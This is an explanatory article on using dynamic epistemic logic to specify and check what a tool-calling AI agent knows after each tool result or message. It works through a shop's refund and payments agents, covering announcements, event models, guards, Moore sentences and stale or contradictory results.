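# Dynamic epistemic logic as a specification of what an AI agent knows after each tool result and message

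## Possible worlds, knowledge and the agent that calls tools

Dynamic epistemic logic is a family of formal logics for reasoning about how knowledge changes when information arrives. It represents what an agent knows as a set of possible situations, and each new piece of information as an operation that turns one such set into the next. Much of the early work dealt with puzzles about card players and children with muddy foreheads. An AI agent built on a language model also receives new information as it works, through results from the software tools it calls and messages from users and other agents. The logic might therefore be used to specify what such an agent should know after each event, and someone could then check what the agent says and does against that specification. As of late 2026, this use is mostly a proposal, though a few early systems exist.

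The static part of the subject came first. Georg Henrik von Wright analysed knowledge with formal logic in the early 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) was the first book about it. Computer scientists began using the logic in the 1980s to reason about networks of processors. The dynamic part began in 1989, when Jan Plaza published a logic of public announcements, in which every agent receives the same information and everyone knows this. Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld independently developed a similar logic that also covered untruthful announcements and announcements to only part of a group. In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki developed a general way to treat events that look different to different agents, which became the dominant approach, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. In *Agents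 as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) count knowledge and belief logics among the less explored ways of specifying AI agents.

### The agent's loop

An agent that calls tools consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles the context, which is all the text the language model will receive: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far. The language model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named piece of software with certain inputs. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the context, and queries the language model again. The cycle repeats until the language model produces a message instead of a tool call. The trace is the recorded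 sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run.

Two details of this loop matter for specifying what the agent knows. First, Codex keeps no memory on the language model's side between queries. The program resends the whole history each time, so the model gets whatever it has learned during the run through the context. Because the context has a maximum length, Codex compacts the history when a conversation grows past a threshold, replacing it with a shorter list of items. Second, the program sits between a tool call and its execution. In the loop that Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents, developers can install hooks, small programs that can intercept a tool call and block it before it runs. A hook is a natural place for a guard, a check that permits an action only if a stated formula holds.

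### A refund that depends on two facts

Suppose a shop runs two agents. The refund agent, *a*, talks to customers and decides on refunds, and the payments agent, *b*, moves the money. For a given order, let r stand for "the return has arrived" and e for "the item is eligible for a refund". At the start, neither agent knows whether either is true. In fact the parcel is still on its way and the item is eligible, so r is false and e is true. The shop permits a refund only if *a* knows that both are true, written K_a(r ∧ e).

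Customer service is a standard test bed for agents that call tools. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes agents that handle returns and exchanges, gather information from the customer, follow business rules and update the shop's records. In *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark with a simulated retail shop, the exchange tool returns an error if the agent calls it on an undelivered order. Because the tool checks the order's status itself, an agent that never looked up the order would still pass the check if it guessed right. The rule K_a(r ∧ e) is stricter because a lucky guess doesn't satisfy it. The rule is also useful when the payment system can't access the warehouse's records and has to rely on what the refund agent has found out.

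### Worlds, knowledge and belief

A possible world settles every fact under consideration. The two facts r and e give four worlds, 11, 10, 01 and 00, where the first digit is for r, the second is for e, and 1 means true and 0 false. The actual world is 01. Each agent has an indistinguishability relation, R_a for *a* and R_b for *b*, which links two worlds when the agent's information is the same in both. An epistemic model consists of the worlds, the relations and a record of which facts hold in each world. At the start of the refund case, neither agent has any information about the order, so each agent's relation links all four worlds to one another.

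Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, treat possible worlds as abstract objects that outsiders use to describe a situation, and do not assume that the worlds exist in the agent's mind. The modeller decides which facts the worlds specify. The standard textbook, *Reasoning about Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1995), says that the description can omit a fact everyone takes for granted but must include anything in doubt that bears on the reasoning. If the shop were unsure whether its lookup tool returns the right order, the tool's correctness would be a third fact and there would be eight worlds.

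The formulas a specification needs then have short truth conditions. In the table, φ stands for any formula, and "everyone" means *a* and *b*.

| Formula | Reading | True at a world w exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| K_a φ | *a* knows that φ | φ is true at every world that R_a links to w |
| B_a φ | *a* believes that φ | φ is true at every world to which a belief relation Q_a leads from w |
| K_a K_b φ | *a* knows that *b* knows that φ | φ is true at every world reachable from w by an R_a link followed by an R_b link |
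| E φ | everyone knows that φ | K_a φ and K_b φ are both true at w |
| C φ | φ is common knowledge | φ is true at every world reachable from w by any finite chain of R_a and R_b links |

At the start, K_a(r ∧ e) is false because R_a links the actual world to three worlds where r ∧ e is false, including the actual world itself. K_a ¬r is also false, even though r is actually false, because *a* cannot rule out worlds 11 and 10, where r is true. *a* would use a lookup tool to learn *whether* r is true. Baltag and colleagues define knowing whether r as knowing that r or knowing that not r, written K_a r ∨ K_a ¬r.

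*Reasoning about Knowledge* requires each R to be an equivalence relation. Every world has a link to itself, links run in both directions, and two links in a row imply a direct one. Because the actual world has a link to itself, whatever an agent knows is true, so no sequence of truthful tool results can make the guard K_a(r ∧ e) hold while the parcel is in transit. Linked worlds also agree on what the agent knows, so a program can evaluate the guard from *a*'s information alone, without finding out which world is actual. The guarantee that knowledge is true depends on the actual world staying in the epistemic model. If the program took a false tool result as true, it could delete the actual world, and K_a(r ∧ e) might then hold in all the worlds that remain.

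Beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false. The relation Q_a leads from a world to the worlds that *a* takes to be open there, and it may leave out the world itself. If the customer writes that the parcel has arrived and *a* accepts this, Q_a leads from 01 only to 11 and 10, so B_a r holds at 01 even though r is false there. The usual logic of belief keeps the other conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) calls consistency (Q_a always leads somewhere) and the two forms of introspection (agents are right about what they do and do not believe). The guard B_a(r ∧ e) would still block the refund, because the item is ineligible at 10. Once *a* had also confirmed that the item is eligible, only 11 would remain open to it, and the guard would permit a refund for a parcel that is still in transit.

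### What one agent knows about the other

Nested knowledge becomes interesting when the agents have different information. Suppose, as a variation on the refund case, that *a* can read the warehouse's record, *b* can read the eligibility record, and each knows which record the other can read. R_a then links only worlds that agree on r, and R_b only worlds that agree on e. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with the same structure, in which two players each see the colour of their own card.) At the actual world, 01, *a* knows that the return has not arrived but not whether the item is eligible. It also knows that *b* knows whether the item is eligible. But K_a K_b e is false, because *a* cannot rule out 00, where *b* knows that the item is ineligible.

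In this variation, agent *a* knows that world 10 is not the actual world, because r is true there. World 10 must still stay in the epistemic model, because for all *a* knows the world is 00, and in 00 agent *b* cannot rule out 10. A program that deleted every world *a* had excluded would get *b*'s knowledge wrong, and with it what *a* knows about *b*. *Reasoning about Knowledge* makes the same observation about a three-card game. If the two agents pooled what they know, only 01 would remain, so they have what the textbook calls distributed knowledge that r is false and e is true.

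Common knowledge is the most demanding entry in the table, and messages that can get lost do not produce it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows this with two generals who must attack together or not at all and can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The same problem arises if *a* must close the customer's case exactly when *b* pays, over a channel that sometimes drops messages. Agent *a* sends "pay this order". When the message arrives, *b* knows of the plan, but *a* does not know that *b* knows. If *b* sends an acknowledgement and it arrives, *a* knows this too, but *b* does not know that the acknowledgement arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level of nesting. No number of messages is enough, as a proof by induction shows. If k + 1 messages were enough, the sender of the last one would act without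 knowing whether it had arrived. The receiver would then have to act even if it got lost, so k messages would already be enough. Repeating this step reduces the number to zero, which is impossible because *b* would never have heard of the plan.

A specification rule that requires C(r ∧ e) before a payment could therefore never permit one over such a channel unless the agents already had that common knowledge. A rule that requires K_b(r ∧ e), or a fixed number of further levels of knowledge, can permit it. Halpern and Moses also describe a case without this difficulty, in which processors share one memory and their knowledge is based on its contents, so whatever any of them knows is common knowledge. Two agents that work only from a single shared log come close to that case.

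### Three things that "the agent knows" can mean

Suppose the warehouse tool has returned "in transit" for the order. The sentence "the refund agent knows that the return has not arrived" then has at least three readings. It can mean that the agent's observations justify that conclusion, or that the language model represents the fact somewhere in its internal computations. It can also mean that the agent's answers and actions fit the fact, for example that it tells the customer to wait and does not call the refund tool. The sentence can be true on one reading and false on another, since an agent might write that the parcel is in transit and then issue the refund anyway.

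Epistemic logic defines the first reading of "knows". *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) contrasts two ways of ascribing knowledge to a machine. The older way looks for stored data structures that encode the fact. The other looks at the information the machine's state carries. Under this definition, a component knows a fact if the fact is true in every overall state of the system in which the component has the same local state. The paper calls this notion external. It is meant for the designer who reasons about the system, and the component cannot use it to answer questions. For this reason, *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of the later textbook, uses the term "ascribing" knowledge, and it allows knowledge to be ascribed even to wires.

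The processors that Halpern and Moses studied follow a protocol, a fixed function from a processor's history to the messages it sends, so a designer who works out what a processor knows can also work out what it will do. In the agent's loop, the program samples the next action from the language model, and no protocol ties that action to the information in the context. The logic therefore provides a standard that the agent may or may not meet. The agent's specified knowledge is what it knows according to the epistemic model after the events so far, whatever the language model does with those events. Conformance is agreement between specified knowledge and what the agent says, does or represents. The logic describes an ideal reasoner, one who draws every consequence of its information. Baltag and colleagues argue that it is safe to assume an opponent reasons this well, but safer to allow for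 failures on one's own side. A shop's refund agent is on the shop's own side, so specified knowledge would be a poor predictor of its behaviour.

The gap between the second and third readings can be measured. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open-weight language models on about 1,700 factual questions. It paired correct answers with incorrect ones and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. It then compared two kinds of scores, one based on the probabilities the language model assigns to its output and the other produced by a simple classifier trained on its internal activations. Measured knowledge was higher with the classifier in all three language models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above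 every wrong candidate, yet the language model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The percentages do not carry over to a tool result in the context, because the study used small language models and facts from training. But the results show that a language model's failure to give an answer is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

The reverse inference is no safer, because a fact can be readable in the activations without affecting the answer. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) reports experiments that test for this effect by deleting the readable content, in this case a country's continent, and comparing the damage to the answer with the damage from random deletions of the same size. In that task, the answer depended on the content late in the computation.

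Even under the first reading, the designer must choose what counts as the agent's local state. Halpern and Moses, who doubt that there is one correct meaning of "knows" for a processor, allow any "view" that is a function of the processor's history. For the refund agent, both the trace and the current context qualify, and they give much the same result until compaction. Suppose *a* looks up the item, learns e, and carries on a long conversation until the program replaces the history with a summary that omits eligibility. If the view is the context, *a* has forgotten e and the guard should block a refund until *a* looks up the item again, whereas K_a e still holds if the view is the trace. Specified knowledge, as defined above, is based on the trace, so a guard could permit a refund when the language model's context no longer contains the line that justified the payment.

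## Tool results as public announcements

The simplest way to update what the specification says the agent knows is to treat each tool result as a truthful public announcement. The formula [!φ]ψ means "after an announcement of φ, ψ is true". Evaluating it means deleting every world where φ is false and checking ψ in the remaining model.

Yamada (2026), in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*, gives the standard definition in two steps. For an epistemic model M, the restricted epistemic model M|φ contains only the worlds of M in which φ is true. The agents keep their links between those worlds, and each world keeps its facts. Then:

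The formula [!φ]ψ is true at a world w of M exactly when, if φ is true at w in M, ψ is true at w in M|φ.

The "if" clause is the operator's truth precondition. If φ is false, it cannot be truthfully announced, and [!φ]ψ is true for every ψ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also defines a stricter operator, ⟨!φ⟩ψ, which requires that φ is true and that ψ holds after φ is announced. The two formulas have the same truth value when the tool result φ is true, but only [!φ]ψ holds when it is false.

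Baltag and colleagues compare this kind of learning to conditioning in probability theory, which discards the outcomes that the evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. An announcement does the discarding but has no probabilities to rescale. It also assumes complete trust in the source. In the refund case, both agents would have to read the lookup results from one shared log, and the lookup tools could never be wrong. (Results that only *a* sees need the event models of the next section.)

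### Calculating knowledge before the result arrives

The five reduction axioms are equivalences that relate what is true after an announcement to what is true before it. *Dynamic Hypersequents for Public Announcement Logic* (2025) lists them compactly. Here p stands for a plain fact such as r or e, and φ, ψ and χ stand for any formulas.

| Axiom | What it covers |
|---|---|
| [!φ]p ↔ (φ → p) | plain facts |
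| [!φ]¬ψ ↔ (φ → ¬[!φ]ψ) | negation |
| [!φ](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ ([!φ]ψ ∧ [!φ]χ) | conjunction |
| [!φ]K_a ψ ↔ (φ → K_a [!φ]ψ) | knowledge |
| [!φ][!ψ]χ ↔ [!(φ ∧ [!φ]ψ)]χ | two announcements in a row |

A specification relies most on the knowledge axiom, which expresses what *a* knows after the announcement in terms of what *a* knows already, namely that ψ would hold once φ had been announced. The first four axioms each move the announcement operator onto a shorter formula, so applying them repeatedly removes the operator, though the resulting formula can be far longer. No such rewriting exists for common knowledge.

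The axioms show that an agent knows a plain fact after its announcement:

1. By the knowledge axiom, [!p]K_a p is equivalent to p → K_a [!p]p.
2. By the axiom for plain facts, [!p]p is equivalent to p → p, which is true in every world of every epistemic model.
3. Agents in this logic know everything that is true in every world of every epistemic model, so K_a [!p]p is always true.
4. The formula in step 1 is therefore always true, and so is [!p]K_a p.

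The same steps, with the negation axiom added, give [!¬p]K_a ¬p. *Muddy Waters* (van Ditmarsch, 2025) contrasts [!p]K_a p with p → K_a p, which is not a law of the logic. An item can be eligible without *a* knowing it, but *a* knows it is eligible after receiving that result from a trustworthy lookup.

The first axiom holds only for plain facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* shows that it fails if "*a* knows q" is substituted for p and q for φ. This gives [!q]K_a q ↔ (q → K_a q), where the left side is always true but the right side is often false. Software that applies these axioms therefore must not store "the refund agent knows that the item is eligible" as another field in the order record.

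### The refund case, result by result

In the starting position, the actual world is 01. Agent *a* looks up the item's eligibility and then the return, and both agents see both results.

| Results so far | Worlds left | Does *a* know whether e? | Does *a* know whether r? | K_a(r ∧ e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11, 10, 01, 00 | no | no | false |
| e | 11, 01 | yes | no | false |
| e, then ¬r | 01 | yes | yes | false |

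The guard blocks the refund at every step, but for different reasons. After the first result, *a* does not know whether the condition r ∧ e is met, and another lookup might settle it. If the parcel had arrived, the actual world would have been 11, the second result would have been r, and the guard would have permitted the refund. After the result ¬r, *a* knows that the condition is not met, so K_a ¬(r ∧ e) holds. When the guard blocks the refund, a program can check K_a ¬(r ∧ e). If it holds, the program can tell the customer that no refund is due yet. Otherwise, it can make another tool call.

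No later announcement can reverse the second outcome. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once an agent in this logic knows a fact, it knows that fact forever.

Agent *b* learns the same things. A plain fact becomes common knowledge as soon as someone announces it, so C e holds after the first result. The two generals could not reach common knowledge with any number of messages, but an announcement produces it in one step because the definition rules out lost or late messages. If the shared log were two copies that synchronise after a delay, the specification would attribute to *b* knowledge about *a* that *b* does not yet have.

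A message from another agent can convey more than its literal content. In the variation where *a* reads the warehouse's record and *b* reads the eligibility record, suppose *b* writes, "If the return has arrived, the item is eligible." An announcement of r → e deletes only world 10, so *a*, which knows that r is false, still cannot tell 01 from 00. But *b* has no access to the warehouse's record, so it can know this conditional only by knowing that the item is eligible. An announcement of K_b(r → e) therefore leaves 11 and 01, and *a* learns e. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyzes a card game with the same structure and notes that Plaza's original logic models an agent's announcements in this second way. For agents built on language models, this requires the considerable assumption that *b* writes only what it knows.

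### Tool contracts

A tool's contract can take the form [!x]K_a φ, "after result x, *a* knows φ". Here x is the formula that the interpreter, the component that turns a tool result in ordinary text into a formal update, assigns to the result. If neither x nor φ mentions knowledge, the reduction axioms turn the contract into

x → K_a(x → φ).

So the contract holds if *a* already knows, before the call, that x implies φ. A designer can check this without running the agent.

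Suppose the shop replaces the warehouse lookup with a carrier's tracking tool, which returns "delivered" (d), and wants the contract [!d]K_a r. Suppose also that the epistemic model has a world, linked to the actual one, where d is true but r is false because the carrier left the parcel at the wrong address. Then the contract fails whenever d is true, and the shop must find a better source or settle for [!d]K_a d, which is not enough for a refund. If the designer leaves that world out, the contract holds, but only because the designer has assumed that carriers never deliver to the wrong address.

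Before a lookup, nobody knows which answer the tool will return. *Bimodal logics with contingency and accident* (2018) handles this case with an "announcement whether" operator, where [?ψ]φ means that φ holds both after an announcement of ψ and after an announcement of ¬ψ. The contract for the warehouse tool is then [?r](K_a r ∨ K_a ¬r), which means that *a* knows whether the return has arrived, whichever answer comes back. A timeout needs a separate entry, and the interpreter can treat it as an announcement of something true in every world, which deletes no worlds.

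### When the order of results matters

An agent may call several tools at once and get the results back in any order. The order does not matter when the results are plain facts. By the last axiom in the table, announcing e and then r is equivalent to announcing e ∧ [!e]r. The axiom for plain facts reduces [!e]r to e → r, and e ∧ (e → r) is equivalent to e ∧ r. Announcing r first gives r ∧ e, which deletes the same worlds. The same argument applies to any number of results that do not mention knowledge, provided the facts do not change in the meantime.

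Unlike plain lookup results, messages about knowledge can have different effects depending on when they are processed. Suppose a supervising program posts the message "the refund agent does not know that the item is eligible", or ¬K_a e, to the shared log. At the start this is true in all four worlds, so it deletes nothing, and a subsequent result e leaves 11 and 01. If the result e comes first, *a* knows e in both remaining worlds, so the supervisor's message is false in both and processing it would delete them. The position of the positive message K_a e also matters, because it is false in all four worlds before the lookup and true in both remaining worlds afterwards. A program that reconstructs specified knowledge from the trace can therefore process plain lookup results in any order, but it must keep every message about knowledge in its original place.

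The same axiom reduces the two announcements to one when the supervisor's message comes first. Announcing ¬K_a e and then e is equivalent to announcing e ∧ ¬K_a e, "the item is eligible and you do not know it".

### A message that becomes false on arrival

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to assert "p, but I do not believe p". A similar sentence makes sense when addressed to someone else. The supervisor might tell the refund agent, "The return has not arrived and you do not know it." In symbols this is ¬r ∧ ¬K_a ¬r. At the start, ¬r is true in 01 and 00, and ¬K_a ¬r is true in every world, so the announcement leaves only 01 and 00. In both of these worlds *a* now knows that the return has not arrived, so ¬K_a ¬r has become false, and so has the whole message.

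Holliday and Icard (2010), in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, explain why this always happens. The sentence can be true only if the agent considers some world possible in which the return *has* arrived, and the announcement deletes all such worlds. The agent can also never know the sentence, because it would have to know ¬r and know that it does not know ¬r. Only truths can be known, so the second implies that the agent does not know ¬r, which contradicts the first. As Hintikka observed in 1962, the agent can still know afterwards that the sentence *was* true.

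Logicians call a formula successful if it always remains true after being truthfully announced, and self-refuting if it always becomes false. Plain facts are successful, but Moore sentences are self-refuting, so the rule "after any message x, *a* knows x" does not hold in general. An interpreter that applied it to a Moore sentence would record a falsehood as knowledge.

Duplicate messages can also cause errors, and many systems resend a message when they receive no confirmation that it arrived. A second copy of a plain fact changes nothing, because the first has already deleted every world where the fact was false. But the supervisor's Moore sentence, though true when written, is false in both worlds that remain after the first copy, so a second copy deletes them both. The program should discard duplicates before updating, or the interpreter should translate the message as a statement about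 what *a* knew when it was written.

A designer can avoid self-refuting messages by restricting the formulas the interpreter may produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem of van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2006) that covers formulas built from plain facts and their negations with "and", "or", K and common knowledge. All of these formulas are successful, and each becomes common knowledge when someone announces it. This restriction is somewhat stricter than necessary, since ¬K_a p is outside this set but is also successful, according to *True Lies* (2016). Checking each part of a message separately isn't enough, because p and ¬K_a p are both successful but their conjunction is the Moore sentence. The order of announcements can still matter when the formulas are successful, as the supervisor's message ¬K_a e showed.

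Holliday and Icard prove that for a single agent with introspection, every unsuccessful formula is a Moore sentence, even if it doesn't look like one, and they give a syntactic test for successful formulas. With two or more agents, formulas can be unsuccessful for other reasons, so a shop with a refund agent and a payments agent would do better to keep to the restricted set than to rely on the single-agent test.

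### False and contradictory results

Suppose the warehouse tool mistakenly returns "arrived" for the parcel that is still in transit. The earlier result e left worlds 11 and 01, and the program now deletes 01, the actual world. Only 11 remains, so K_a(r ∧ e) holds there and the guard permits the refund.

The formal definition doesn't expose the error. At 01, r is false, so the truth precondition fails and both [!r]K_a(r ∧ e) and [!r]¬K_a(r ∧ e) are true. For the same reason, a tool can satisfy the contract [!r]K_a r while returning false results. The contract covers only what *a* learns from a true result, not how often the tool is wrong. The stricter formula ⟨!r⟩K_a r is false at 01, as it should be, but the program would need to identify the actual world to evaluate it.

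Contradictory results cause a more visible failure. If the agent starts again with four worlds and the warehouse tool returns r and later ¬r, the first result leaves 11 and 10, and the second deletes both because r is true in each. Yamada defines the restricted epistemic model only if at least one world satisfies the announced formula, whereas Holliday and Icard allow an empty one. A program that deletes worlds from a list will end up with an empty list. Knowledge means truth in all the linked worlds, so when there are no worlds, every knowledge claim is vacuously true. The guard K_a(r ∧ e) therefore passes, and so would K_a ¬(r ∧ e). This mistake is easy to make in code because Python's `all()` returns `True` for an empty list.

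The obvious repair is to check, before each update, that at least one world would survive it, and to stop if none would. This check catches the contradiction but cannot determine which of the two results was wrong. If the first was wrong, the program deleted the actual world when it accepted that result. The check can also catch the contradiction too late. If the results arrive in the order r, e, ¬r, the guard permits a refund after e, and the agent may have paid it before ¬r arrives. The check can also fail when both results are correct. If the parcel is in transit on Monday and arrives on Thursday, announcing ¬r and then r would leave no worlds. Handling this case requires updates that change facts, which the next section introduces.

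Other versions of the operator avoid some of these failures. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's version keeps all the worlds and deletes only the links to worlds where the announced formula is false. After a false result r, the actual world is still in the model and *a* has a false belief, just as when it accepted the customer's message that the parcel had arrived. But *a* has no way to notice the error. According to an axiom in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), what an agent believes after a false announcement is exactly what it expected to be true after a truthful announcement of the same formula.

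Contradictions remain a problem in this version too. After r and then ¬r, *a* has no links left and believes everything. Repeating a self-refuting formula has the same effect: Yamada proves that for each such formula there is a fixed number of repetitions after which every agent's beliefs are inconsistent. For a Moore sentence, two are enough. The *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes a cautious variant, in which an agent ignores any announcement that it already believes to be false. Its beliefs stay consistent, but the first result always wins. If the tool wrongly returns r and later corrects itself, the agent disregards the correction. (Soft updates, which reorder worlds instead of deleting them, allow an agent to change its mind, and a later section covers them.)

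Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, instead let a fact be both true and false in some worlds, to record conflicting information. Both r and ¬r can then be announced, and the worlds where r is both true and false remain. The conflict does not spread to other facts, so *a* can still know e without also knowing ¬e. But *a* can know both r and ¬r in this logic, so K_a(r ∧ e) would still hold after the conflicting results, and the refund guard would need an extra condition. The logic has an operator for "r is free of conflict", and a guard that also required *a* to know this would block the payment until a more reliable source had settled whether the parcel arrived.

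## Messages that only some agents see, and actions that change the facts

Public announcements cover only results that both agents receive together. But a tool call's output often goes only to the agent that made the call, and some calls change the facts as well as report them. Event models can describe both cases.

### Event models and product update

An epistemic model describes which situations are possible. An event model describes, in much the same form, which events might be taking place. It consists of:

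- a finite set of events;
- a relation for each agent, S_a for *a* and S_b for *b*, which leads from an event to the events the agent considers possible while it happens;
- a precondition for each event, which must be true for the event to occur;
- postconditions, which give the new value of each fact that the event changes.

Baltag, Moss and Solecki's original event models had no postconditions. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2008), in *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, use a later version that has them. Their product update combines an epistemic model with an event model by three rules:

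1. The new worlds are the pairs (w, f) in which w is an old world, f is an event, and the precondition of f is true at w. No other pairs survive.
2. Agent *a*'s new relation leads from (w, f) to (v, g) exactly when R_a leads from w to v and S_a leads from f to g.
3. A fact is true at (w, f) exactly when the postcondition of f for that fact was true at w. If f does not change the fact, it keeps its old value.

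The new actual world is the old one paired with the event that happened. By the second rule, an agent can tell two pairs apart if it could already tell the worlds apart or can tell the events apart. A public announcement of φ is the special case with a single event, whose precondition is φ.

### Three ways for *a* to read the warehouse's record

At the start of the refund case, neither agent can tell any of the four worlds apart, and 01 is the actual world. Agent *a* then looks up the return and reads "in transit". The possible events are *arrived*, with precondition r; *transit*, with precondition ¬r; and *nothing*, which can occur in any world. None of these events changes a fact, and *a* can always tell them apart. The versions below differ in what *b* notices, but in each one *a* ends up knowing that the return has not arrived and not knowing whether the item is eligible.

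| What *b* notices | Events *b* considers possible | Surviving pairs | Does *a* know whether r, according to *b*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the call but not the result | *arrived*, *transit* | 4 | *b* knows that *a* does |
| nothing, but *b* knows that *a* may have looked | *arrived*, *transit*, *nothing* | 8 | *b* does not know |
| nothing, and *b* assumes that nothing happened | *nothing* | 8, of which 6 are reachable | *b* wrongly believes that *a* does not |

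If the shared log records tool calls but omits their outputs, agent *b* might see the call but not the result. The event model then contains only the events *arrived* and *transit*. Each world satisfies exactly one of their preconditions, so the surviving pairs are (11, arrived), (10, arrived), (01, transit) and (00, transit). Agent *b* cannot tell any of them apart and has learned nothing about the parcel. But *a* knows whether r in all four, so *b* knows that *a* knows, and this is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such an event a semi-private announcement.

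If *b* cannot see the call but knows that *a* may have made it, the event model also contains the event *nothing*. This event can occur in all four worlds, so it adds four world-event pairs. In those pairs *a* does not know whether r is true, and *b* cannot rule the pairs out. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2026) gives an example with the same structure, in which Bob cannot tell whether Anne has read a letter. The model in that example starts with two worlds and ends with four.

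When *b* assumes that nothing happened, the preconditions are the same, so the same eight pairs remain. But S_b now leads from every event only to *nothing*. From the actual pair, (01, transit), *a*'s relation leads to that pair and to (00, transit), while *b*'s leads to the four pairs with *nothing*. From any of those four, both agents' relations lead only to pairs among those four. So (11, arrived) and (10, arrived) cannot be reached from the actual pair and do not affect what anyone knows or believes there. Agent *b* is mistaken about *a* but not about the parcel, on which it has no opinion.

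This last version also describes *b*'s beliefs instead of its knowledge. Product update preserves equivalence relations if the relations in the event model are also equivalence relations, but here *b*'s relation does not lead from the actual pair to itself. When *b* cannot see *a*'s tool calls, the version in which *b* is unsure is usually the better specification. If *b*'s instructions mention that *a* has a lookup tool, *b* has no grounds for ruling out a lookup.

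Suppose the shop lets *b* pay only if *b* knows that *a* has checked on the parcel, K_b(K_a r ∨ K_a ¬r). *b* can then pay only if *b* saw the call, although *a* made the same call and received the same result in all three versions. The program must therefore record who could see each event as well as the event itself. It also needs an event model for every message, unless it leaves free-form messages without formal meaning, as one guard architecture does.

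A designer can work out such results before the call. For an event f, the reduction axiom for knowledge is:

[f]K_b ψ ↔ (pre(f) → K_b [g]ψ for every event g to which S_b leads from f)

Here [f]ψ means that ψ holds after f, and pre(f) is the precondition of f. In the shop's rule, ψ is "*a* knows whether r". Agent *b* knows beforehand that ψ will hold after *arrived* and after *transit*, so it will know ψ after a lookup that it sees. But it does not know that ψ will hold after *nothing*, so the rule fails when that event is added.

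The preconditions must also cover every case. In *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), an action is applicable from an agent's point of view only if at least one of its events can occur in each world the agent considers possible. A lookup with the single event *arrived* fails this test because *arrived* cannot occur at 01 or 00. But the test would not detect a missing timeout event, since *arrived* and *transit* already cover all four worlds.

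### Tool calls that change the facts

To describe the refund, the designer needs a third fact, m, meaning "the refund has been paid". At the start, m is false in every world. The event *pay* has the postcondition that m becomes true. If both agents observe the payment, m is true in every surviving pair and is therefore common knowledge.

The guard K_a(r ∧ e) determines when the shop permits a payment, whereas the precondition of *pay* determines when a payment can happen at all. If a hook blocks every payment that fails the guard, the designer can use K_a(r ∧ e) as the precondition too. Anyone who sees a payment then learns that the parcel has arrived and the item is eligible.

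Without the hook, that choice would be a mistake. Suppose both agents know that the item is eligible, *b* has seen *a* look up the return but not the result, and *a* orders the payment even though it read "in transit". The actual world does not satisfy the precondition, so the update deletes it. Only the world in which *a* read "arrived" remains, so according to the specification, *b* now knows that the parcel is back. If an agent may break the rule, the precondition should include only what the payment system enforces.

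A postcondition can also depend on facts the agent does not know. Suppose the payment service checks each request itself and pays only if r ∧ e is true. The new value of m is then the old value of r ∧ e. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that events which only set facts to true or false can replace any event of this kind. Here the designer would split the request into *paid*, with precondition r ∧ e, and *refused*, with precondition ¬(r ∧ e). If the service replies "paid" or "refused", *a* can tell these events apart and learns whether r ∧ e was true. If the service replies only "request received", *a* does not learn whether the customer has the money.

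A timeout on a lookup deletes no worlds, but a payment may have gone through before the connection failed. A timeout on a payment therefore needs two events that *a* cannot tell apart, one that makes m true and one that changes nothing. If *a* knew beforehand that the shop had not yet paid, it no longer knows this after the timeout. A guard that permits payment only if K_a ¬m holds then blocks a second attempt until *a* has looked up the status of the first. Without an event for the timeout in the specification, K_a ¬m would still hold and the guard would permit a second payment.

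### Results that go stale

Suppose *a* looks up both facts on Monday, so that only 01 remains, and the parcel arrives on Wednesday. The result ¬r was true when *a* read it but is false by Wednesday. Nothing in the trace shows this, and K_a ¬r still holds in the specification. If *a* looks again on Thursday and the program processes the result r as an announcement, the program deletes the only remaining world.

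The specification omits the return's arrival, which *a* did not observe. The designer can describe it with two events that *a* cannot tell apart: *arrives*, which makes r true, and *nothing*. Applied before Thursday's lookup, this event model turns the single world 01 into two pairs, (01, arrives), where r and e are both true, and (01, nothing), where r is still false. Agent *a* therefore no longer knows whether the return has arrived. Thursday's result then deletes (01, nothing), so K_a(r ∧ e) holds and the guard permits the refund. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi give an example of the same form, in which Bill flips a hidden coin and Anne considers it possible that this has happened.

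Because no message reports the change, the program must apply this event model itself, for example whenever a set time has passed since the last lookup. The designer has to decide how each fact can change and how quickly. If a parcel stays in the warehouse once it has arrived, the update preserves K_a r and removes only K_a ¬r. Eligibility can change from true to false, when the return period ends. An event that may make e false removes K_a e, and the guard then blocks the refund until *a* has checked again.

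If the program inserts this event too rarely, the guard may rely on outdated results. If it inserts the event after every step, *a* can never know e when it pays, because the event follows even the latest lookup. A payment tool that checks eligibility as part of the payment avoids this problem.

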